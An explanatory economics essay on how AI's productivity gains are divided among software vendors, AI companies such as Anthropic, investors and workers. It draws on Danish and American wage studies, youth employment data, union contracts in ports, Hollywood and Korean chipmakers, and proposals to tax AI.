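An outsourcing firm's contract determines who gets the gain first. Suppose a firm bills a client for 10,000 hours of programming at $60 an hour and pays its staff $40 an hour, for a profit of $200,000. If AI agents halve the hours and the client pays by the hour, the client saves $300,000 and the firm's profit falls to $100,000, before AI fees. Under a fixed price, the client still pays $600,000 and the firm's profit doubles to $400,000, again before AI fees. The firm keeps the extra profit until the contract ends and a competitor offers to do the work for less. Under both contracts, the firm needs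 half as many hours from its programmers.

Jose names Accenture, one of the largest consulting and outsourcing firms, among the companies whose strong earnings helped software shares recover. Accenture also advises companies on adopting AI, so it can earn from the change even if it loses some programming work. An agency that only writes code to a client's specification doesn't have this second source of income.

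Freelance platforms take a percentage of what clients pay, so a platform that charges 10% earns $1,000 on a $10,000 project. If AI agents bring the price down to $2,000, it earns $200 and needs five times as many projects to earn the same amount. Cheaper projects will attract some new clients, but other clients will build the software themselves.

App stores are better protected because they control access to customers. Apple and Google have typically taken between 15% and 30% of what users pay for apps. If agents lead to ten times as many apps and users spend 20% more in total, the stores' income rises by 20% while the average app's income falls by 88%. The stores earn their share whichever apps succeed. Developers may also have to buy advertising to get noticed, which the stores sell.

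### Investors

Venture investors buy part of a young company in exchange for the money it needs to grow. A founder who had to pay five developers $200,000 each a year for two years needed $2 million, and might have sold a fifth of the company to get it. If agents cut that cost to $200,000, the founder can raise it at the same valuation by selling 2%. When the company later sells for $20 million, the investors get $400,000 instead of $4 million.

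AI companies need far more capital than such startups did. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. In November it raised $81.34 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Buyers paid $83 a share, and the price was around $100 soon after trading began.

Anthropic's losses partly reflect investors' gains. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for stock, and had to record a loss when the notes rose in value. The noteholders gained a similar amount, at least on paper.

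### AI companies as the new middlemen

A company that drops a software vendor and builds its own software with a coding agent replaces one supplier with another. Davis imagines plumbers, café owners and accountants in Detroit who make all their own software, but points out that they would still need something like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic depends on Google and Amazon for investment and computing.

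Anthropic's quarterly revenue is already larger than Salesforce's. Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, more than 11 times as much as a year earlier (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*), while Salesforce's record quarter was $11.6 billion. Since Salesforce grew as well, much of what customers pay for AI seems so far to be in addition to their spending on software. Some of it may be money they would otherwise have spent on staff.

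Anthropic passes much of this money on. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, on revenue of $11.6 billion. At that rate, about $24,000 of the $50,000 AI fee in the licence example would pay for data centres and chips. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also comes through middlemen, namely online marketplaces run by its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

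By the end of September, Anthropic had promised to spend $895.4 billion on infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Most of the contracts that Tully examined can't be cancelled. The company made an operating loss of $536 million in the third quarter, after charges that included $5 billion for hardware it had to buy at short notice.

### Competition from downloadable models

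How much an AI company can charge depends on what its customers could use instead. Customers can download some models and run them on their own computers, or rent them from any of several hosts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January at four months. AI companies may have stronger unreleased models, but customers can't buy those.

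Downloadable models are also cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best one scored three index points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much.

A model with a lower price can cost more overall if it fails more often. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per task and a downloadable one costs $1 but fails 20 percentage points more often. The downloadable model saves $9 per task, so it is cheaper overall only if a failure costs less than $45 to find and repair. That is about 34 minutes of work for a developer who earns $80 an hour, so the downloadable model makes sense for routine work that a computer can check, and the closed one for work where a person has to find and fix the mistakes. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly predicts that downloadable models will gain most in repetitive automation.

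Habit and the inconvenience of switching also protect the closed models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of the market for coding AI in large companies at 54%, and argues that it is so deeply built into their systems for testing and releasing software that a competitor's better score won't displace it. Customers can still use it less, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already cut back because of the cost.

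### How much innovators usually keep

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the work to major industries and again concluded that innovators keep a tiny fraction of the value.

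The estimate depends on how much innovators capture at first, which Nordhaus put at about 7%, and on how quickly competitors take it away, about 20% a year. If a is the first share, e is the yearly rate at which it erodes and d is the rate at which people discount the future, then innovators keep roughly

a × d / (d + e)

With d at 9%, this gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%.

AI companies could do better than that average because few firms can afford to build the best models. If they captured 30% at first and lost it at the same speed, they would keep about 9%. But downloadable models take about four months to catch up. If the AI companies' advantage halved in that time, the rate of loss, e, would be about 2.1 and they would keep only 1%. They can restore their advantage by releasing a new model, but they have to pay to build each one.

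Large capital costs don't guarantee large profits. Airlines need expensive planes and often have few competitors on a route, but many make little profit. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, so what Anthropic pays to rent data centres would not count as its gain. If demand is lower than expected, AI companies with contracts they can't cancel will prefer to sell computing cheaply rather than leave it idle, and their customers will benefit. If computing stays scarce, its owners and the chip makers can charge more.

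The 2.2% figure is therefore a good reason not to assume that whoever makes the AI will keep the money. It is much less useful as a forecast for this industry, because it averages over half a century and thousands of products, most of which had more suppliers than frontier AI has.

### One-person and very small firms

If neither vendors nor AI companies can keep the gains, some of the money could go to people who build and sell software on their own. Counts of new businesses are a poor measure of whether this is happening. In the United States, these counts usually record applications for a tax number, and many applicants never sell anything. Applications also rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.5 million in 2023, before coding agents were in wide use, so a high number now may not be due to AI.

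New app releases have a similar problem, because an app counts as one release whether it has a million users or none, and an agent can help a person publish one in a weekend. In the app-store example, releases rose tenfold while the average app lost 88% of its income. A boom in releases could therefore leave independent developers worse off.

Income is the better test, but an average isn't enough. In 2018 the US Census Bureau counted 26.5 million businesses without employees, with total sales of about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $49,000 each before expenses. That figure covers every trade and includes many people who work for themselves only part-time. Software incomes are probably more unequal than most, because one popular product can serve everyone. If one developer in a hundred makes $5 million and the other 99 make $5,000 each, the average is about $55,000, even though almost all of them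 earn too little to live on.

A solo firm should count as earning its owner a living only if the owner makes about as much after expenses as they could in a job, and does so for several years. Business registrations and app releases don't show how many firms meet that test. The number also matters to employed developers, because employers have little reason to fear that they will leave to build alone if most people who try it earn less.

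Developers who already know their customers probably have the best chance. An accountant who has spent ten years working with dental practices knows what their software gets wrong and who might buy a replacement. A large vendor may ignore a market of 300 practices, but if each paid $500 a year, one person could take in $150,000 a year. The accountant would still have to support the software, including when it failed on the last day of the tax year.

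## Whether productivity gains have reached workers' pay, hours and jobs

Most people who use AI at work are employees, so they gain only if they earn more, work less or have better job prospects. Some of the best data on pay come from Denmark, where tax records show what every employee earns each month.

### Pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024. The surveys covered 11 occupations that chatbots could help with, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers, and each drew about 25,000 complete responses from people at 7,000 workplaces. The economists linked the responses to tax records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

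Chatbot users earned about 7% more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Studies of office computers had the same problem. Alan Krueger found in 1993 that Americans who used computers at work earned more, and in 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied that Germans who used pencils at work did too. Once Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for the earlier difference, they found no effect of chatbots on pay. Their results rule out an average change of more than 1% by June 2024.

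Users said chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working hours on average. Controlled experiments often find productivity gains above 15%, but they tend to study the occupations that gain most, under conditions more favourable than those in an ordinary office. Developers and marketing staff whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots reported saving about 7%.

The survey also asked whether chatbots had changed people's earnings. By comparing these answers with the time people said they had saved, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the gain reached workers' pay. For someone who earns $80,000 a year, 2.8% of working time is worth $2,240, of which $67 to $157 would reach their pay. This share was higher where employers encouraged chatbot use. Other economists found that in Sweden, about 26% of a change in a worker's own productivity reaches that worker's pay.

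The 3% to 7% pass-through figure comes from workers' self-reports, and Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution about it. The tax records are consistent with a much higher rate. If productivity rose by 2.8% and pay by less than 1%, the pass-through was below about 36%, so it could have been as high as the 30% in the earlier bargaining example.

Any effect on pay should be easier to detect among people who saved more time. Someone who saves an hour of a 7.4-hour day saves about 13.5% of their working time, so a pass-through of 30% would have raised their pay by 4%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable raise among people who saved that much, though estimates for smaller groups are less precise.

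*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a newer version of the study, followed pay until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. It again found no effect on earnings, this time ruling out changes above 2%. Most of these workers negotiate with their employers every year, so they had chances to ask for higher pay. The result was similar for teachers, whose union agreements set pay centrally, and for developers, who mostly negotiate their own. 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

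Chatbot users who changed occupation did better, with earnings that grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Users were also more likely than non-users to make such a change, especially to IT support, which requires no formal qualification. People often change occupation because the new job pays more, so AI can't account for all of the difference in earnings growth. But the result fits Autor's argument that AI can help people into work that used to require scarcer expertise, which would give them a better alternative to their current job.

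Several things could explain why everyone else's pay stayed the same. Workers may have overestimated the time they saved, or spent it on things their employer didn't value. People who started using chatbots on their own, without their employer's endorsement, were also in a weak position to ask for a raise. Others may have been content with easier work at the same salary.

Comparing users with non-users would miss any gain that employers shared with both. That probably didn't happen on a large scale, because the 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings stayed at about 20%. The study also can't show whether employers kept the gain, because its data on company finances stop in 2022. It covers chatbots, which mostly advise people, and its figures end before there were coding agents like those of late 2026, which can finish tasks that take a person days.

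### Pay in American occupations

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They classed an American occupation as highly exposed to AI if people used Anthropic's model Claude for an above-median share of its tasks. To estimate what would have happened to each of these occupations without AI, they combined less exposed occupations into a mix whose earnings had followed the same path before ChatGPT. By August 2025, weekly earnings in the exposed occupations were on average $89 (in 2010 prices) above the estimate, or about $4,600 a year, while unemployment had hardly changed.

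Both studies could be right, because they make different comparisons. The Danish study compares accountants who use chatbots with accountants who don't, while the Chicago study compares accountants with people in occupations such as roofing. If AI made all accountants more valuable, only the Chicago study would detect it. But its estimate would also include the effect of anything else that had raised accountants' pay since 2022.

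An occupation's average pay can rise even when nobody gets a raise. Suppose an occupation has 80 senior workers who each earn $100,000 and 20 juniors who each earn $60,000, for an average of $92,000. If four juniors leave and employers don't replace them, the average rises to about $93,300.

A change in how the American survey behind the Chicago study records high pay may matter more. To protect privacy, the survey doesn't publish the exact pay of the highest earners. Until April 2024, it listed everyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning $2,884. Since then, it has listed the top 3% of earners at their average pay, so people above the old limit now count for roughly what they earn. If a tenth of an occupation earns more than the old limit, and those people average $4,500, the change alone raises the occupation's recorded average by $162 a week, or about $110 in 2010 prices.

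Exposed occupations tend to pay well, so the new rule affects them most. Their recorded earnings rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the rule but describe no correction for it. Much of the $89 could therefore come from how the survey reports high pay, and the Danish records are better evidence for now.

### Which tasks AI takes over

An average can also hide raises for some people and pay cuts for others. Autor and Thompson's history of accounting clerks and inventory clerks shows how the same technology can raise pay in one job and lower it in another. After adjusting for inflation, inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 an hour in 1980 to $12.43 in 2018, while accounting clerks' pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

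*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) sets out the model behind this history in full. Its two main assumptions are that each person in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't do, and that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, but not the reverse. Software therefore lets more people into an occupation when it takes over the hard tasks, and fewer when it takes over the easy ones.

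An occupation that loses tasks and gains no new ones needs fewer people, even if the remaining work is as hard as before. The table shows how each change would affect an occupation, compared with the rest of the economy.

| What AI does to the occupation | Pay | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over its easier tasks | Rises | Falls |
| Takes over its hardest tasks | Falls | Rises |
| Reduces the amount of work, but not its difficulty | Falls or stays the same | Falls |

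Routine code is the easy part of a senior developer's job but the hard part of a junior's. If an agent writes that code, the junior might be left with trying out new features and passing on users' complaints, which an analyst who has never programmed could also do. Autor and Thompson therefore expected junior developers' pay to fall, while more people might enter the job.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records up to June 2026. It found that after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the gap has narrowed recently. The study's first edition, in August 2025, found that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

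Higher pay and fewer jobs match the first row of the table. Employers may now expect a beginner to do what a second-year developer used to do, and pay more for it. But average pay would also rise if employers had mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. In that case, the young developers who still have jobs may be earning no more than they would have without AI.

The effect on an occupation can also reverse as the technology changes. In Autor and Thompson's example, software in Amazon's warehouses first took over the thinking and left staff to count and carry. Amazon now wants robots to do much of the carrying, which could leave fewer but more technical and better-paid jobs. Senior developers could instead get raises while agents write routine code, then pay cuts if agents become good at design.

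### Jobs for people in their early twenties

The payroll data cover far more than software jobs. They come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and include 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do or help with.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by 10%. This left young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups down 19% relative to the other three, compared with 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across all the firms.

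The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young people in exposed occupations were, if anything, less likely to leave their jobs than before. Studies of pay usually follow people who have a job, so they can miss the effect on those who weren't hired. If a company keeps its ten developers on the same salaries but doesn't hire an eleventh, average pay stays the same even though the person who would have been hired misses out on a whole salary.

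Base pay in occupations exposed to AI has hardly changed relative to pay elsewhere. These figures leave out bonuses and company stock, which make up a large part of many developers' income, so they would not show any AI gains that a company shared through stock.

The effect of AI on employment also depends on how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into those where the model does the task and those where it helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where the model mostly does the task, and one standard deviation more of such use went with about 10% fewer young workers. More use of AI to help with tasks had no clear effect on young people's employment, but went with slightly higher employment among people over 40.

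Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. When their first edition came out, Google economists blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates lowers one estimate of the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points, and the gap kept growing after rates peaked. That sensitivity measure is imperfect, since it mainly reflects industries that produce goods.

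Education is a more serious difficulty. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimate from 18 points to 9. Something else, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates' prospects. Or AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind that in the least exposed by 2.2 points in the survey and 13.2 points in the ADP data. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, so new and small companies may have hired some of the young people large ones turned away. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes part of the difference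 to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar drops in young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

Humlum and Vestergaard can check this more closely in Denmark because they know which employers encourage chatbot use. Young people's share of jobs in the exposed occupations fell there too, by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of 8%. It fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. On the most pessimistic reading of their figures, those workplaces could explain 0.14 points of the fall, less than a quarter of it.

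### Companies that buy AI and companies that expect to

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that some companies hire more after they start paying for AI. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and bills, and Simon works for the data company Revelio Labs. They matched Ramp's payment records with online career profiles for 21,559 American firms, and compared firms that had started buying AI with similar firms that started later.

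The top third of adopters by AI spending per employee had 10.2% more staff over the next two years than the comparison firms, with 12% more entry-level staff and 6.3% more entry-level engineers. The other adopters showed no clear change. The top third paid AI suppliers about $34 a month per employee, and the rest paid less than $3.

The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, so 10.2% is about three people. Their AI bills were roughly $11,000 a year, while three more people at the firms' average salary would cost about $377,000. AI could bring in enough new business to cover those salaries. But a start-up that has just raised money may also buy AI and hire people in the same month because it already planned to expand. In 3 of the 11 months tested before the heavy spenders adopted AI, their staff numbers had already moved differently from the comparison firms'.

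Small firms also add few jobs in total. The 1,664 heavy spenders employed about 44,000 people, so a 10.2% increase amounts to about 4,500 jobs. The lighter spenders employed about 768,000, and their estimated 0.6% fall would mean 4,600 fewer jobs, though that estimate is too small to distinguish from zero. Kharazian and colleagues may well be right that a beginner has a better chance at a firm that invests heavily in AI, but their data don't show that AI increases the number of jobs overall. They also didn't estimate how pay or profits changed after firms adopted AI.

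Companies can also cut jobs before they use AI. In the Harvard Business Review survey, ten times as many executives had made large cuts in anticipation of AI as because of AI already in use. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that hiring freezes made in anticipation of AI might explain why young Danes fell behind both at workplaces that had embraced chatbots and at those that hadn't. Comparing adopters with other firms can't detect the effect of expectations they share.

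If the remaining staff keep up after such a cut, the company's owners gain the saved salaries without any help from AI. Suppose the company dismisses ten of its 100 employees and then finds that AI makes the other 90 each 5% more productive. They produce as much as 94.5 people did before. Unless each of them does almost 6% more work, the company has to accept lower output or hire again.

Executives may also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make for other reasons, so the survey is weak evidence about what AI did. It is better evidence about bargaining, because an employee who believes the company could soon replace them with AI may not ask for a raise, even if the technology isn't ready.

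### Hours and workload

The Danish records show no change in working hours either, again ruling out effects above 2%. Users said they saved 2.8% of their time, or about an hour in a standard Danish week of 37 hours. They could give more than one answer when asked what they did with the saved time. 85% said they moved on to other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took longer breaks or had more leisure.

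An hour a week adds up to more than one full week of work over a year of 46 working weeks. If the salary stays the same, the employer gets that week for nothing, a small real-life version of Yegge's developer who does ten times the work for the same pay. But the employer gains only if the extra work is worth something, and an hour spent improving a presentation that was already good enough helps hardly anyone.

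AI also creates work. Even where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said the tools had added to their workload. Some did more of the same tasks, and others took on new ones, such as checking a chatbot's writing or fitting chatbots into their team's work. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking quality or following rules on AI use. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also had new work because of them, mostly dealing with pupils who used them.

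These answers suggest that AI has made the working day fuller without shortening it. Whether that makes work harder depends on the tasks. A developer who no longer writes routine tests may enjoy spending the time on design, or may find a whole day of difficult decisions exhausting, as Yegge did. Recorded hours don't help much here, because they usually don't show when a salaried employee checks on an agent at ten in the evening or finishes early at home.

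### The labour share

If output grows faster than total pay, the labour share falls. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of American gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. That share was clearly higher around 1970.

The share had already fallen well before ChatGPT came out. Chatbots and coding agents can't have contributed to that earlier fall, or to the gap between pay and productivity after 1973.

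AI may have reduced the labour share a little further since then. Suppose half of all employees use it, save 2.8% of their time and produce that much more, and none of the gain reaches their pay. Output then rises by 1.4%, and a labour share of 50% falls to 49.3%. The fall could become much larger if coding agents bring much bigger gains and still little of that gain reaches workers' pay.

The labour share can also fall when no employer is keeping a gain from its staff. Data centres and chip factories need a lot of equipment and few people. If workers receive 50 of a country's income of 100, and a new industry adds 2 of income but pays its workers 0.4 of it, the labour share falls from 50% to 49.4%, even though nobody has taken a pay cut and the new industry's workers have gained.

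Nor does the labour share show which employees gain, since it counts a chief executive's salary and a junior developer's in the same way.

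## The political fight over sharing the gains

Little of AI's productivity gain has reached most workers' pay so far, and unions, politicians and even some AI companies have proposed ways to change that. Their proposals alter different parts of the bargaining formula, with very different results. In the earlier example of a developer whose employer can fall back on AI, the two together produce $150,000 a year. The developer's fallback is $60,000 and the employer's is $80,000. With a bargaining share of 0.3, the developer's wage is $63,000.

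If a union raises the bargaining share to 0.5, the wage rises only to 65, because the surplus to divide is 10. If the union instead wins a contract that bars the employer from replacing the developer, the employer's fallback drops to zero and the surplus grows to 90. The wage then rises to 87, even at the old bargaining share.

| Proposal | Wage | Developer's total income |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 63 | 63 |
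| A union raises the bargaining share to 0.5 | 65 | 65 |
| A contract bars replacement | 87 | 87 |
| A tax of 20 on an agent that replaces someone | 69 | 69 |
| A tax of 20 on every agent, paid out to workers | 63 | 83 |
| A public dividend of 10 for everyone | 63 | 73 |
| Staff own a tenth of the company | 63 | 71.7 |

A tax on every agent costs the employer 20 whether or not the developer stays, so the wage doesn't change, and the developer gains only if the government pays out the revenue. A tax that applies only when an agent replaces someone raises the wage, but it brings in no money here because the employer keeps the developer. A tax office would also struggle to show which agents had replaced anyone. A dividend that people get with or without a job doesn't affect bargaining. If staff own a tenth of the company, the developer also gets a tenth of the 87 that the employer keeps.

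Union contracts mainly help people who already have a job. A graduate who can't get hired can gain from a dividend, but not from a ban on replacing current staff.

### Contracts that limit replacement

American dockworkers have one of the strictest limits on automation. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents them on the East and Gulf Coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. The contract that followed runs until September 30, 2030. It rules out fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning any that work without human interaction, according to Supply Chain Dive (2025). Employers must also involve the union much earlier when they plan to buy software or machines. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the deal.

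FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that employers may still introduce limited automation if they guarantee union jobs. This is close to the best case in the formula for dockworkers, because output per worker can rise while employers still need them. Their pay will also rise by 62% over the six years, or about 8.4% a year. The strike probably did more to win that raise than any gain from new machines.

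Hollywood's writers won their main AI protections with a five-month strike in 2023. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and they can't make writers use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026). The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps these rules but adds little. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the Writers Guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss payment for the writers, according to the guild's summary.

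A right to discuss payment is much weaker than a right to be paid. The studios did not want to set rates for AI licences in this round of talks, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. The guild concentrated on its health fund, which will get at least $321 million in extra contributions. AP (2026) reported in April that 90% of the members who voted had approved the contract.

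A staffing rule that doesn't mention AI may protect writers better, because it requires studios to employ them however good AI gets at writing scripts. On some television series, studios have to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. From 2027 the rule will cover more shows on pay television and streaming services.

Actors approved their own four-year contract in June 2026. Producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Union leaders expect this to keep AI actors rare. But a producer might argue that saving on expenses such as hotel rooms counts as additional value, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how arbitrators interpret the phrase.

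This kind of contract is better suited to ports than to software. The port employers signed one agreement covering the whole coast, and a ship bound for New York can't easily unload somewhere else. A software company that promised never to replace its developers would have to compete with companies that hadn't. If those rivals cut their prices, its developers' work would lose value and it might close. Developers would probably need a contract or a law that covered most of the industry.

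### Profit sharing in South Korea

South Korean unions have won much larger sums by demanding a fixed share of profits. In 2025 SK hynix, which makes memory chips for AI data centres, agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool every year for ten years, without a cap. It expects a profit of 250 trillion won in 2026, which would give each of its 35,000 employees about 700 million won, or roughly $500,000 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*).

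Samsung's unions then threatened an 18-day strike. In May 2026 their members approved a deal that sets aside 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for special bonuses (Quartz (2026)). About 78,000 employees can each expect around $370,000 this year (Sobhan (2026), *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). Samsung will pay the bonuses only if it meets certain targets, and in shares that employees must hold for a time (JURIST (2026), *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union*).

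These employees benefited from AI without having to use it, because AI companies were short of memory and that made the employees' output more valuable. Like the West Coast dockworkers of 1960, they could also stop production that their employer couldn't quickly replace. Developers at most companies have neither advantage.

The deals leave out almost everyone else. If SK hynix's pool of 25 trillion won were split equally among South Korea's roughly 29 million workers, each would get about 860,000 won, or $620. Even within Samsung, staff who make phones and televisions protested that chip workers got far more, and a smaller union asked a court to block the agreement. Samsung's largest union reportedly lost its majority status after a sharp drop in membership (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

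SK hynix reopened its bonus deal after a year because it wanted to pay much of the bonus in shares. The production workers' unions rejected a plan to pay 60% in shares, then accepted half in September, with 57% in favour. Opponents formed a new union. Some shareholders sued the chief executive, arguing that bonuses tied to profit need shareholders' approval (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*).

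The workers had good reason to prefer cash. SK hynix's share price fell from 2.919 million won in June to 1.5 million in August. An employee with 350 million won in shares at the peak would have lost about 170 million on paper. Employee ownership gives workers part of the owners' gains, but it also ties their savings to the company that pays their wages.

Employers and investors have objections too. Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, says that a profit share is close to a "free option" for South Korean workers, because they gain in good years and labour law makes it hard to dismiss them in bad ones. SK hynix can now defer up to 3% of wages when it makes a loss, but that is only 3 million won on a salary of 100 million. The chairman of its parent group has also suggested that the scheme might need to be completely revised if it harms shareholders or suppliers.

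Demands for a share of profits have spread beyond Samsung. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that Hyundai Motor workers held a partial strike in July to demand up to 30% of profit. Their union also wants a veto over new technology, and has said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement".

The government responded in September with guidelines on what unions may strike over. Unions can bargain over bonuses, but employers don't have to negotiate over bonuses set as a fixed percentage of profit, and staff can't lawfully strike for them. The labour ministry reasoned that companies also need their profits for investment, research and shareholders. The decision to adopt AI is also off limits, but unions can bargain once it leads to a concrete plan for job cuts. Existing agreements remain valid. According to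 박 (2026), in *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만…노동계·경제계 모두 "불만"*, one of the main union federations wants the ministry to scrap the guidelines, while employers complain that strikes over staff transfers could still hold up new factories.

The labour minister said Samsung's planned strike could have been illegal under the new guidance (Lim, 2026, *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*). Unions that later seek a similar deal may therefore find it hard to get one.

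The rule on AI could matter more for developers. By the time a company has a concrete plan for job cuts, it usually has a working system and its fallback is already 80, so a union that can bargain only then has little surplus to claim. American law has a similar limit. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled in *First National Maintenance* that a company closing part of its business for economic reasons must bargain over the effects on its staff, but not over the decision itself.

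### A shorter week for the same pay

Workers can also take productivity gains as shorter hours. Some Australian dockworkers are demanding a shorter week without a pay cut, arguing that they should share in efficiency gains. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2024 that would lower the threshold for overtime pay to 32 hours a week over four years and forbid employers to cut pay in return. He repeated the idea in a 2025 report on AI and jobs. The bill would do little for most well-paid programmers unless Congress also ended their exemption from overtime law.

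Staff at the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, who include software engineers, had a four-day, 32-hour week that management could withdraw. Their union went on strike in October 2025 and got it written into their contract. Kickstarter is a small company that had already tried the arrangement, so the case doesn't show that a large employer would agree to it.

The more time AI saves, the more a company can shorten the work week without losing output. Danish chatbot users said they saved 2.8% of their working time, which would cut a 40-hour week to about 39 hours. At the job-search company Indeed, AI saves employees six hours a week, according to its chief revenue officer. That would allow a 34-hour week, but Indeed plans to use the hours for creative work and innovation.

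### Taxing AI and giving everyone a share

Governments can tax those who gain from AI and compensate those who lose, including people union contracts can't help, such as freelance translators and graduates without jobs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models which taxes could do this. It divides workers into three groups. The first, which includes routine coders, can be replaced by AI. The second, which includes software architects, builds AI and has skills that other companies also want. The third, which includes nurses and many managers, neither builds AI nor can be replaced by it.

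As AI improves, the first group's wages fall, the third group's rise in line with national output, and the builders' rise faster. While AI is still taking over the first group's tasks, the model's equations give the ratio of a builder's wage to a replaceable worker's as

(Φ × A)^(1/α)

where A is the productivity of AI, α is the builders' share of the cost of making it, and Φ is a constant that depends on α. If α is 0.5, doubling AI's productivity makes the ratio four times as large. The number of people in each group doesn't appear in the formula. Retraining coders as AI engineers would therefore help those who switched, but it wouldn't narrow the gap between the two wages.

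Since the economy grows, taxes could leave all three groups better off than before AI. The tax rate needed depends on the government's goal. Suppose it only wants to keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living. It might need $10 early on, when the builders earn $100, and $20 later, when they earn $400, so the tax rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the government wants replaceable workers to share equally in the growth, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves.

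In the competitive version of the model, AI companies make no profit, so the tax falls on the well-paid people who build AI. If a single company controls AI, the government can tax its profit. But when AI is first spreading, this profit grows more slowly than replaceable workers' losses, so the builders also have to pay until a tax on AI profits alone is enough.

Jackson and Kanik assume that tax rates don't affect how much people work, and that a government can tell the groups apart. In practice, highly taxed engineers might move abroad. It is also hard to tell a coder who lost work to AI from one who lost it to a recession, which is an argument for helping people on low incomes whatever the cause.

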